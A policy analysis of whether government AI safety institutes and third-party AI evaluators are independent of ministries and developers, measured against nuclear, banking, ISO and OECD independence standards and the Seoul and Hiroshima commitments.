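| Conflicting duties: separation from those who promote the industry (IAEA) | Unmet. Until September 2026 its technology chief also advised the prime minister on AI and helped to establish data-centre zones. | Unmet. It assists industry with standards and advocates for US interests. |
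| Staff movement: the body controls risks from its staff's relationships (ISO) | Unknown. Senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The answer depends on who may test a former employer's models. | Unknown. Federal ethics rules restrict work on matters involving a recent employer, but managers can grant exceptions. |
| Access: a legal right to the information it needs (IAEA, Basel) | Unmet. It did not get Mythos 5.1. | Unmet. It relies on agreements, although its government can put pressure on developers. |
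| Decisions: its own judgement at every stage of a facility's life (IAEA) | Inapplicable. It authorises nothing. | Inapplicable. It authorises nothing, although its department has restricted exports. |
| Publication, to government: independent advice up to the highest level (IAEA) | Met. Its directors' November letter went to the prime minister. | Unknown. Its published evaluations don't show what it tells the White House. |
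| Publication, test results: no commercial or other pressure compromises them (ISO) | Unknown. It has published unfavourable results about named models, but drafts and access agreements would be better evidence. | Unknown. Its DeepSeek evaluation criticised a foreign company, which is a weak test of pressure from American ones. |

Adding up the marks would be a mistake, and the Basel Committee warns its own assessors against it. Several of AISI's failures stem from its lack of a statute, which could set the director's term and give AISI a right to see models. A reviewer who counted the missing statute, term and right of access separately would count the same gap three times. AISI could also fail on all three and still publish honest reports.

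The two institutes also fail the test of conflicting duties for different reasons. AISI's ministry wants investment from AI companies, but Reuters says Britain is not home to any major developer, although this overlooks Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. The US government wants American companies to win, so an unfavourable report on an American model would probably harm CAISI more than AISI.

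### Whether there is a decision to protect

The argument against calling these bodies regulators is that the nuclear and banking rules protect kinds of decisions that AISI doesn't make. If a minister pressured its staff, no model would gain or lose a licence.

Giving AISI a regulator's independence would also have drawbacks. AISI calls itself a startup in the government, and much of its effectiveness comes from being there. An official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has led it, and it has priority on public supercomputers and the backing of the prime minister's office. A statutory agency with its own board would take years to create and might lose some of these advantages.

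But a tester makes decisions too. Suppose AISI finds, three weeks before a model's release, that a determined user can defeat its safeguards in a few hours. AISI's staff have to decide whether to call this a serious weakness or a known limitation, whether to tell the minister that day, and whether to publish before or after the release. No licence depends on these choices, but they might affect the release date. Burnham's reaction to the November letter shows how much AISI's judgement can influence a government, and AISI says its work also informs the companies' decisions.

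The government now publicly relies on AISI's independence. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to companies for the "independent evaluation" of their models, and wants the G20 to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. Another government considering this offer would want to know whom AISI is independent of, which the word "independent" alone doesn't make clear.

Voluntary access also makes it unusually easy for a developer to put pressure on the tester. A bank that resents its supervisor can lobby, complain or sue, all of which take time and leave a record, whereas a developer that resents AISI can just say that its next model isn't ready to share. The tester's lack of powers is therefore an argument for giving it more protection.

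Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, argued in a September letter to the US Senate's leaders that companies' voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow. They asked for audits that are both mandatory and independent. These demands are separate, because a law that compelled developers to submit their models would remove their leverage over access, but CAISI would still have a duty to help the industry, and AISI would still be in the ministry that promotes it.

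The IAEA's definition is therefore a good way to decide whether an institute is a regulator, but an institute that falls outside it may still need its independence protected. The criteria on budgets and conflicting duties apply whether or not an institute can issue licences. A ministry that wants investment from AI companies has the same motive to soften a test report as to soften a licence condition.

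### Powers or goodwill

Nobody in Britain has a specific duty to act when AISI finds that a model is dangerous. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, wants Parliament to close this gap with a new law. Its July report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), praises AISI's technical capacity but objects that AISI relies on companies' cooperation and that its findings don't lead to regulatory action. The report proposes a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions on their release and intervene when it identified harm.

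The government defends voluntary testing by saying that it already works. According to eWeek, Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that AISI had received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, although he didn't rule out legislation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access, but they still credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Cooperation may also produce better tests than compulsion would. AISI ran its July experiments with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, and a company forced to comply might supply only its ordinary product.

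A law would also be hard to draft. As eWeek points out, it would have to specify whether testers examine only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. The two can behave very differently, and a definition Parliament wrote this year could be out of date by the time a regulator applied it.

Later events have weakened Narayan's evidence. Two months after he gave it, AISI did not have Anthropic's newest model, and the MPs who wrote to the government in September asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The same episode also weakens the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, because British law cannot bind the White House, which reportedly asked for the delay. Parliament could forbid a company to release a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, but the company would then have to choose between displeasing its own government and selling late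 in Britain. It would probably sell late. The University of Surrey's researchers propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access, which would address this problem more directly.

Legal powers would help most when a company was reluctant to cooperate for its own reasons, which is the case that matters most for independence. The Ada Lovelace Institute has the better argument here, because a developer that could not refuse would lose its easiest way to influence a report. But a body that could block a release would also come under more pressure, so the new regulator would need every protection in the IAEA and Basel standards. AISI now has few of these protections, which is a good reason not to give it the powers without changing anything else.

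### Adviser or laboratory

If the institutes aren't regulators, they may be more like the technical organisations that advise nuclear regulators. AISI's November letter was this kind of advice, since its directors gave an expert judgement and Burnham decided what to do with it. The IAEA's rules for advisers would suit this part of AISI's work. They would limit how far ministers could direct the institute's conclusions, and require someone to check its advice for signs of a conflict of interest, such as one arising from its research partnership with Google DeepMind.

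But those rules depend on a regulator that takes the advice, and Britain has none for advanced AI. The regulator proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute could fill that role if Parliament kept it separate from AISI, which would then be an ordinary technical support organisation. In the United States, CAISI may already be close to being one, if it supplies the technical judgement behind the White House's reviews.

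In its testing, AISI is more like a laboratory than a regulator. ISO's impartiality clauses do not require a statute or a licensing power, so AISI could start to meet them without waiting for Parliament. It would have to list the risks to its impartiality from its partnerships, its staff's previous employers and its ministry's aims, and show how it deals with each one, which an outside assessor could then check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for private firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Unless the service also assessed AISI, private firms would have to prove their competence to an outside body but the state's own tester would not.

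The comparisons with a testing laboratory and a nuclear adviser cover most of what the institutes do and fit better than the comparison with a regulator, but both miss the problem of access. A laboratory's client brings in the sample because it wants a result, and a nuclear adviser sees the reactor's drawings because the regulator can demand them. AISI has to persuade a developer, and sometimes the developer's government, to give it access each time a new model appears. Neither the rules for laboratories nor those for nuclear advisers require a reviewer to ask whether a tester that published an unfavourable report still got the next model.

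## The Seoul commitments and the network of institutes

Around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments and AI companies agreed on four texts about AI safety. Together, these texts are the closest thing to an international promise that someone other than the developer will examine the most advanced models. They also led to the Network, whose members are the AI institutes. The Network would be an obvious choice to write a benchmark for their independence.

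The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the three texts that governments signed. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, is a copy of the text that companies signed. None of the four texts is legally binding.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Wording on outside testing | Whom it commits |
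|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Support for AI safety institutes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies" | Governments, politically |
| Statement of Intent on AI safety science, an annex to the Declaration | The same leaders | Praise for public institutions that "facilitate AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance" | Governments, which state an "ambition" to form a network |
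| Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative | An "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" | Governments, for models from their own jurisdictions that could pose severe risks |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | Companies should consider outside results "as appropriate, such as by independent third-party evaluators" | The companies, voluntarily |

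MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the companies' commitments in February 2025.

None of these texts sets conditions that a tester must meet. The ministers wanted "credible" evaluations but didn't specify what would make an evaluation credible. The word "independent" appears only once in the three government texts, where the ministers mention an interim scientific report. The companies' commitments apply the word to evaluators but don't define it, although they end with definitions of "frontier AI" and "home governments". A developer could hire a consultancy it partly owned and claim to have used an independent evaluator without contradicting the commitments.

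The companies' text lists independent evaluators separately from developers' home governments and from "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the United States, so under this wording the US government decides which other public bodies are suitable to test their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute. Complying would not have broken their Seoul commitments.

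In the last commitment, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess their models' risks. A company could comply by publishing a statement that no outsider does. That would have some value, since customers and legislators could cite it, but a company that did use an outside evaluator would not have to disclose what it paid the evaluator or whether it read the evaluator's report before publication. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they would respond to severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies and found that in each one the company said it intended to explore accountability mechanisms such as third-party oversight, which it could do without adopting any.

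### A network without entry conditions

In the Statement of Intent, the leaders also expressed an ambition to promote international standards. The Network's members first met six months later in San Francisco. Governments had decided the membership among themselves. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement and were potential members, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that an American announcement that September confirmed Kenya as the final member instead. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

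Members did not have to provide evidence of independence to join the Network. Shortly before its first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, observed that it had no formal procedures for determining eligibility or making decisions. They thought of it as a gathering of organisations rather than a single organisation. The Network had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes did most of the administrative work.

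The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) adds no conditions. It describes the members as "technical organisations" and includes "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, presumably because some countries did not yet have an institute. The members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, and qualified each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The only thing the members clearly have in common is a mandate from their governments, which is little evidence that they are independent of those governments.

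Adan and her co-authors proposed tiers of membership, with conditions for core members on resources, cybersecurity and commitment to AI safety. They worried about capture by industry, and their remedies would apply to the Network's own meetings. Companies would be observers at most, would attend only the working groups that needed their expertise, and might have to comply with the Seoul commitments to be admitted. A working group on the Network's priorities would not necessarily include them. These rules are sensible for meetings, but they would not help anyone detect whether a member had already adopted a developer's view of the risks.

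Industry was involved in the Network from the start. According to NIST's November 2024 fact sheet on the launch, leading developers attended the San Francisco meeting. The AI Safety Fund, an independently administered collaboration between developers and philanthropies, pledged $1 million for research on the Network's agenda for AI-generated content. The pledge was a small part of the more than $11 million committed, mostly by governments, and it was for research rather than for institutes. But the mission statement has no rule on when the Network may accept such help.

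At the launch the members also published a *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). They agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The statement mentions independent evaluators only in the paragraph on reproducibility, as people who could repeat and check an assessment. The paragraph on stakeholders is more troubling for independence, because it recommends a multistakeholder approach to interpreting results and includes the private sector among those whose views assessors should consider. A developer often knows best why its model behaved oddly in a test, but it also has the strongest motive to call the behaviour harmless. The statement does not suggest recording what the developer asked the assessors to change.

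### Three joint tests

The members have carried out three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which was completed in November 2024. It examined the general academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its abilities in several languages and its tendency to make claims that a supplied text doesn't support. NIST reports that small differences in method could affect the results. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second test, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

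The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). For fraud and leaks, the testers gave two models 158 tasks from eight datasets. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap in them, such as posting tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it, but refusing a harmless one counted as a failure.

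Two other models then graded the agents' behaviour, and human annotators checked the grades. The testers calculated

discrepancy rate = tasks on which the human and the grading model disagreed ÷ tasks that the human could assess.

A similar calculation could help measure independence. If several institutes tested the same model separately, and the institute in the developer's own country kept finding it safer than the others did, a reviewer would have reason to ask why. The comparison would give evidence of how independent an institute is in practice, without relying on interviews or statutes.

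The exercises so far don't allow such a comparison. Singapore ran the main tests of fraud and leaks for everyone, although France and South Korea added variations. Three members ran evaluations in the cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Seah and colleagues identify the fraud and leakage models only by letters and treat the methods as more important than the scores. The United States is not on their list of participants, so the exercise offers no comparison with the institute closest to most of the leading developers.

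Institutes could also disagree because of the small differences in method that NIST noticed, so they would have to agree on a method before anyone could blame bias. The comparison would probably have to use models already on the market. Adan and her co-authors advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network, partly because the information is sensitive and partly because companies might become less willing to cooperate with any institute. The check would therefore be unavailable just before a release, when pressure on a tester is likely to be greatest.

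### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Britain became the Network's coordinator. The American institute had been its first chair. The announcement of the new name doesn't mention suggesting solutions to the risks of advanced AI, which was part of the 2024 mission statement.

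In February 2026 the Network published what its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- Their methods should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable.
- They should test for a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, depending on the purpose.
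- They should check the quality of both the design and the results, even when resources are limited.
- Their reports should describe each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Evaluators should state how uncertain the results are, and design tests that reflect real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

An evaluator that belonged to the developer could follow all eight. The five open questions don't cover independence either. They are about whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models. The simplest explanation for the omission is that the scientists at the workshop kept to scientific questions. Members also discussed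 the questions with the AI industry, which may have had little interest in adding one about independence.

By July, members had written papers on three of the questions. According to AISI, France's institute, for instance, advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what result would change that decision.

The Network's guidance for third-party evaluators, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, appeared in the same month. It sets no requirements for an evaluator's funding, governance or conflicts of interest, but its technical advice helps anyone reviewing an evaluator's independence, because following it makes a biased test harder to hide.

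For example, evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities. The guidance recommends dividing the test questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning the settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why, as well as how many attempts the model gets at each task. An evaluator that chose the settings or number of attempts to make a client's model look harmless would have to document that choice or falsify the record. The glossary describes it as best practice to preregister, which means agreeing on the experiments before receiving the model.

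The guidance also calls for evaluators to keep full logs, with the exact version of the model and the code. But it doesn't give outside reviewers the right they would need to see these records.

The guidance's advice on debugging could make evaluators less independent. A fault in the way a company or an evaluator runs a model can lower its scores, so the guidance recommends checking that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's own figures or with other published evaluations, and investigating large discrepancies. This is a good way to find such faults, but for a new model, the developer's figures may be the only ones available. If an evaluator looked for errors only when its results differed from the developer's, its results would drift towards the developer's even if nobody applied pressure.

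The guidance also accepts that evaluators will often be short of money, but leaves open what they should do first when they are. Under the nuclear and banking standards, a shortage of money is itself a threat to independence, and the government has a duty to correct it.

### Whether the members could write their own benchmark

The case for having the Network write the benchmark is mostly practical. Its members already meet and test models together, and they have finished one guidance document, so nobody would have to found a new organisation. An institute that has negotiated for access to a model also knows better than most lawyers what an access agreement should contain.

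The members could write a demanding standard even though it would be used to judge them. Bank supervisors wrote the Core Principles and human rights institutions drafted the Paris Principles, and many members of each group fail to meet their own group's standard in full. Both groups had a reason to be demanding, because their members could cite a standard that requires fixed terms and adequate budgets when asking a reluctant minister for them.

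AI institutes would have the same reason to want strict rules for ministers, but less reason to want them for companies. A director would welcome a rule against dismissal without cause, but would be less keen on one that kept her best engineers away from their former employers' models. A draft from the Network would therefore probably be stricter about government than about industry, as the banking standard is, although industry influence is the main concern for AI testers. It might not be strict about government either. AISI is part of a ministry, and the American institute is in the Network to advocate for American interests, so neither can easily sign a text that its government dislikes.

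The renewed focus on measurement is less of an obstacle, because disclosing possible conflicts of interest is part of normal scientific practice. Journals routinely ask authors to declare who funded their work. The members already want transparent methods and are discussing report templates. They could add a few lines to a template for evaluators to state who paid for the evaluation, which of the testers had recently worked for the developer, what the access agreement allowed, and who read the draft and what they changed. These disclosures would supply evidence that a benchmark would need and that nobody now collects in a standard form. They would not be a benchmark themselves, since an evaluator could disclose a serious conflict and still comply.

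### Three possible groups of authors

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write safety standards for advanced AI with the institutes' help. It rates each on responsiveness (how fast the group could write and revise a standard), legitimacy (how widely others would trust the result) and technical expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
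|---|---|---|---|
| The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, working through the Network | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low |

The standards it covers are for developers and their models, such as thresholds for unacceptable risk or plans for responding to incidents. It lists "engaging external experts for independent scrutiny" as a possible further topic, but doesn't discuss how to tell whether the experts are independent.

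For an independence benchmark, the ratings for speed and knowledge of AI would matter less and the rating for legitimacy would matter more. ISO typically revises its standards every five years, which is very slow for a test of a model's abilities. That is less of a problem for rules on who appoints an institute's director or who pays an evaluator, because those questions don't change with each new model. ISO also has experience writing impartiality rules for laboratories and inspectors. The paper rates the Seoul group low on legitimacy mainly because its members are mostly rich countries and China might reject their work. If the benchmark assessed the institutes, they would also have a stake in the result, which is a further reason to rate the group low. On these grounds, the ISO committee looks like a better choice than its ratings suggest.

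The paper warns that the ISO route could lead to capture by industry, because most members of the committee lack deep expertise in AI and rely on stakeholders at home. It proposes making AI institutes the main advisers, since they would represent the public interest. This is reasonable for most safety standards, but a benchmark of independence is meant to test whether the institutes do represent the public interest, so it can't be built on that assumption.

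The best approach is probably to split the drafting. The Network's members could draft the rules on access and publication, which need their experience, and submit them to ISO, as the paper suggests for other standards from the Seoul group. People with no connection to an institute or a developer would need to write the rules on staff and money. Even this would take political support, because most institutes, including the British one, would need a wider mandate to write standards.

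### The five questions for Seoul and the Network

Under the Seoul texts, developers should consider outside evaluations and explain what role outsiders play, and governments should promote such evaluations. The July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators covers only their methods. None of these documents gives anyone a duty to make an evaluator independent or keep it independent.

The words "credible" and "independent" are not criteria, because no evaluator could be shown to have failed them. The guidance does include some practices that an evaluator can fail to follow, such as keeping the questions used to tune a test separate from those used for the final score.

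A company's safety framework and public explanations provide evidence of whether it kept its commitments, and an evaluator's logs could show whether it followed the guidance. None of these records would show who could dismiss an institute's head or who removed a paragraph from its report.

No one judges compliance. The companies report on themselves, and neither the mission statement nor the guidance provides for members to review one another.

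The Seoul texts set no penalty for failure. A company that changes its approach has to publish its reasons, and one that breaks a commitment risks bad publicity. The Network could make full membership depend on a review of independence, much as GANHRI reserves voting rights for human rights institutions with an A rating, but it would first have to agree on who votes.

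## The Hiroshima Process and the OECD

The G7 governments asked AI developers for "independent external testing" seven months before AI companies promised in Seoul to consider the results of independent evaluators. The G7 did not define the term either. It later put the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, in charge of monitoring this request. The OECD has also advised governments for years on keeping regulators independent, and that advice contains much of what its AI work lacks.

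### Independent testing in the Hiroshima texts

The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part) began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. In a statement of 30 October, the G7 (2023) welcomed two voluntary texts for organisations that develop advanced AI. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* lists eleven principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* restates the eleven principles as actions and adds detail. The G7's digital ministers endorsed both texts on 1 December as part of a wider package (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*).

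Under the first heading, both texts call on developers to employ "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". "Independent" describes the measures, not the people who carry them out, and neither text explains what the measures should be independent of. Suppose a developer hires a contractor, chooses the tests and receives the only copy of the report. The testing is external. It is independent if the word means only that the contractor's staff don't answer to the developer's managers, but not if it means that the developer can't control the result.

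The code gives more guidance on when to test and what to test for. Developers should test at several checkpoints, particularly before release, and pay attention to risks such as cyberattacks, help with chemical weapons and models that copy themselves. For each significant release, they should publish a report with details of their safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But the developer writes this report, and the code gives outside testers no right to publish their own, so a developer could summarise a critical finding in one mild sentence and still claim to have followed the code.

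Action 10 is more promising because it encourages developers to work with standards organisations on technical standards, including standards for their own testing methods. The G7 could ask for a standard on testers' independence in the same way, though the code mentions only methods.

### Thirty-nine questions for developers

In March 2024 the G7 promised to monitor how developers applied the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) says that the G7's working group then asked the OECD to find a way to do this. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris.

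The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions under seven headings, from risk identification to the use of AI for the public good. In question 1(f), organisations state whether and how they use "external independent expertise" to assess risks and, separately, whether outsiders can report incidents and vulnerabilities. No question covers who pays the outside experts, what they may see or whether they may publish.

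The OECD had listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026 by the end of November 2026. They came from large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and from the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta and xAI were not on the list. The French developer Mistral AI pledged in May 2026 to report but was not yet listed either.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD checks that an organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. OECD staff do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from the list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but it would probably have to learn of a false answer from a journalist or a former employee.

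*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 reports and draws on a survey of people who work on AI and interviews with some of them. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave figures that would let a reader judge how well the tests worked. The developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere.

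The OECD (2025) found from the first round of reports that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate risks. The OECD doesn't verify their answers, so this finding only covers what the organisations say they do.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire. The main changes it announced were a simpler format, separate questions for developers and for companies that use their models, links to a catalogue of tools, and coverage of AI agents (OECD, 2026). The independence of outside testers was not among them. Several questions now have tick boxes as well as space for text, which makes answers easier to compare, according to *Inside AI risk management*, a blog post by OECD staff.

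Tick-box questions could also be useful for independence. "Did any outside tester have the right to publish without your approval?" is a yes-or-no question, and a false answer would be easier to expose than a vague paragraph. Companies may resist going much further. Bogen and colleagues recount that when researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring the reports, organisations that had submitted them objected.

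### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic reported in the first round, on 15 April 2025. The table compares their answers to the questions on testing in their reports, each titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | The US and British institutes, METR, Apollo, and a network of individual experts. | None named. The answers refer readers to Anthropic's website. |
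| Payment | Not mentioned. | Not mentioned. |
| Access | More than 100 individual experts tested versions of GPT-4o over several months before release. The length and level of the institutes' access are not given. | Not described. |
| Right to publish | OpenAI reports testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". Whether testers may publish is not mentioned. | Not mentioned. |

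OpenAI disclosed more, but not about the points that determine independence. The phrase "where possible and relevant" leaves the choice to OpenAI, and readers can't tell how often it has decided that a finding didn't meet that condition.

Anthropic's approach has a different drawback, which is that its report links to a page of voluntary commitments that can change after the report is filed. *Voluntary Commitments* has evidently changed since then, because it names METR, AISI and CAISI as "independent organizations" that have tested Anthropic's models, and the American institute only became CAISI in June 2025, two months after Anthropic filed its report. The page also calls two government institutes "independent" without explaining what they are independent of.

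Companies can give more specific answers when they are asked more specific questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades developers on their safety practices and records outside testers' access in fixed categories. Its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that testers' longest continuous access to OpenAI's GPT-5 before release lasted between two and three weeks. The highest level of access was to a version of the model without safety training or filters. These details help readers judge the testing. Three weeks may be too short to test an agent thoroughly, while access to a model without safeguards lets testers measure what a malicious user could do with it.

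The same record lists Microsoft's AI red team among the external evaluators. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so these testers work for a company that profits from OpenAI's success. They may be excellent testers, and Microsoft has its own reasons to avoid selling a dangerous model. But this ownership tie would probably rule out type A, the most independent class under ISO's rules for inspection bodies. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the questionnaire distinguishes external evaluators with such ties from those without them.

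Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of their reports outsiders have audited, who the auditors were, when they did the work and what they found. Naming the auditor would let a reader look up obvious ties such as Microsoft's. Readers still wouldn't know who paid for the audit or who controlled the draft unless the OECD asked about that too.

### The OECD AI Principles

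The Hiroshima texts build on the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD's members adopted in 2019 as a formal recommendation and updated in May 2024. The OECD text has five principles for "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, and five recommendations for governments.

Under the fifth principle, accountability, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems", according to their role and the context. The 2024 update moved two duties under this heading and expanded them. Actors should keep data, processes and decisions traceable so that others can analyse a system's output, and they should manage risks throughout the system's life. Traceability helps outside testers, who need records to work from. But the principle doesn't specify to whom actors should be accountable, so a developer that answers only to its own board could claim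 to comply.

An outside tester is arguably an AI actor too, because the OECD counts testing as a stage in an AI system's lifecycle. If so, the tester is also accountable for its work, but the OECD does not specify to whom.

The five recommendations to governments cover investment in research, the data and computing that AI needs, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Under the third, which comes closest to oversight, governments should review and adapt their regulatory frameworks and "assessment mechanisms" for AI to encourage innovation and competition. The principles contain no criteria that an oversight body must meet, so a government could follow all five recommendations without an AI institute or regulator, or with one funded by the country's largest AI developer. The OECD wrote the principles to be broad enough for dozens of governments to accept, and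 a rule about the tenure of an institute's director would have been too specific.

### The OECD's advice on regulators

A different part of the OECD's work, on regulatory policy, does have such criteria. In the 2012 *Recommendation of the Council on Regulatory Policy and Governance*, the OECD advised governments to have a consistent policy on regulatory agencies, so that agencies decide "without conflict of interest, bias or improper influence". It also described three situations in which a government should consider making a regulator independent:

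- The public needs to see that the regulator is independent of politicians and of those it regulates.
- The regulator oversees both public and private bodies under the same rules.
- Its decisions can significantly affect particular interests, so its impartiality needs protection.

The first and third fit Britain's AISI quite well, except for the word "regulator". AISI's findings can embarrass a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the British government presents AISI's tests to the world as independent.

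*The Governance of Regulators* (2014) added seven principles covering role clarity, undue influence, decision-making, accountability, engagement, funding and performance evaluation. Some are more flexible than their nuclear equivalents. The IAEA bars governments from giving a nuclear regulator duties that might compromise safety, whereas the OECD accepts potentially conflicting functions if combining them clearly benefits the public and the regulator can manage the conflict. AISI could cite the OECD's position to defend working with developers to repair their safeguards, but it would have to show how it manages the conflict.

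The most practical text is *Creating a Culture of Independence* (2017), which the OECD developed with its Network of Economic Regulators, whose members oversee markets such as energy, telecoms and rail. The guidance starts from the observation that influence on a regulator concentrates at certain "pinch points", such as the appointment of a new head, the setting of a budget and the days before a major decision. An AI institute would have its own pinch points, particularly after a developer has read a draft report and before it has handed over its next model.

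The guidance has five dimensions.

Role clarity means that the law and public documents separate the regulator's job from the ministry's. Ministers may set long-term policy, but they should communicate with the regulator through formal channels and on the record. Ministers will find it harder to call the regulator about a pending case if both sides know that someone will write down what was said.

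To be transparent and accountable, a regulator should consult those its decisions affect, publish its decisions with reasons, and report to the legislature. These steps make interference harder, as does recording the justification for each decision, which the IAEA advises.

To be financially independent, a regulator needs enough money, and nobody should be able to use the source of that money or the process for granting it to punish the regulator. Multi-year budgets help. The OECD accepts fees from industry, but under its 2014 principles a regulator should not set its own fees without outside oversight.

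To protect the independence of leadership, the guidance recommends that governments choose heads and board members through an open process, give them fixed terms and define the grounds for dismissal. It also covers the jobs leaders take after leaving office. A head who hopes to join a regulated company has a reason to please that company during her last year in office.

The guidance goes furthest beyond the nuclear and banking standards in its fifth dimension, staff behaviour. This covers recruitment, pay, conflicts of interest, moves to industry and the habits that staff learn from their managers. An engineer who has seen a colleague praised for standing up to a company will behave differently from one who has seen a colleague reassigned for doing so.

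### Scoring a regulator

The OECD also surveys governments about how they organise their regulators and publishes the results as indicators. It scores independence, accountability and scope of action separately, from 0 for the most effective arrangements to 6 for the least effective. The survey covers regulators in sectors such as energy, telecoms, rail and air transport.

A simplified example with four equally weighted questions shows how such a score works. An invented rail regulator has a law that guarantees its independence (0 points). The minister may guide its work programme but not its decisions on individual cases (3). Its head has a single fixed term (0) but can join a train company the day after leaving (6). The regulator's score is

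(0 + 3 + 0 + 6) ÷ 4 = 2.25.

This average looks respectable, but it hides the answer that should worry a passenger most. The real survey has more questions, so a single bad answer counts for even less. It also records mainly formal arrangements, which don't reliably predict behaviour. The indicators are more useful as a list of questions than as an overall judgement, and dozens of governments have already agreed to answer those questions about their regulators.

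### A draft for AI institutes

Each of the five dimensions can be phrased as a question that an AI institute could fail. The draft wording below is not the OECD's.

| Dimension | Question for an AI institute | Document that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Role clarity | Is the institute free of any duty to promote AI, attract investment or favour its own country's developers? | The statute, or the minister's written instructions if there is no statute. |
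| Transparency and accountability | For every report on a named model, does the institute record who read the draft, what changes they asked for and which ones it made? | The review log for each report, checked against the first draft and the published version. |
| Financial independence | Is the budget fixed for at least three years, and does the institute refuse money, free computing and other benefits from developers? | The budget settlement and a register of everything developers have supplied. |
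| Independence of leadership | Does the head have a fixed term, defined grounds for dismissal and no other post in government or industry? | The head's contract and declaration of interests. |
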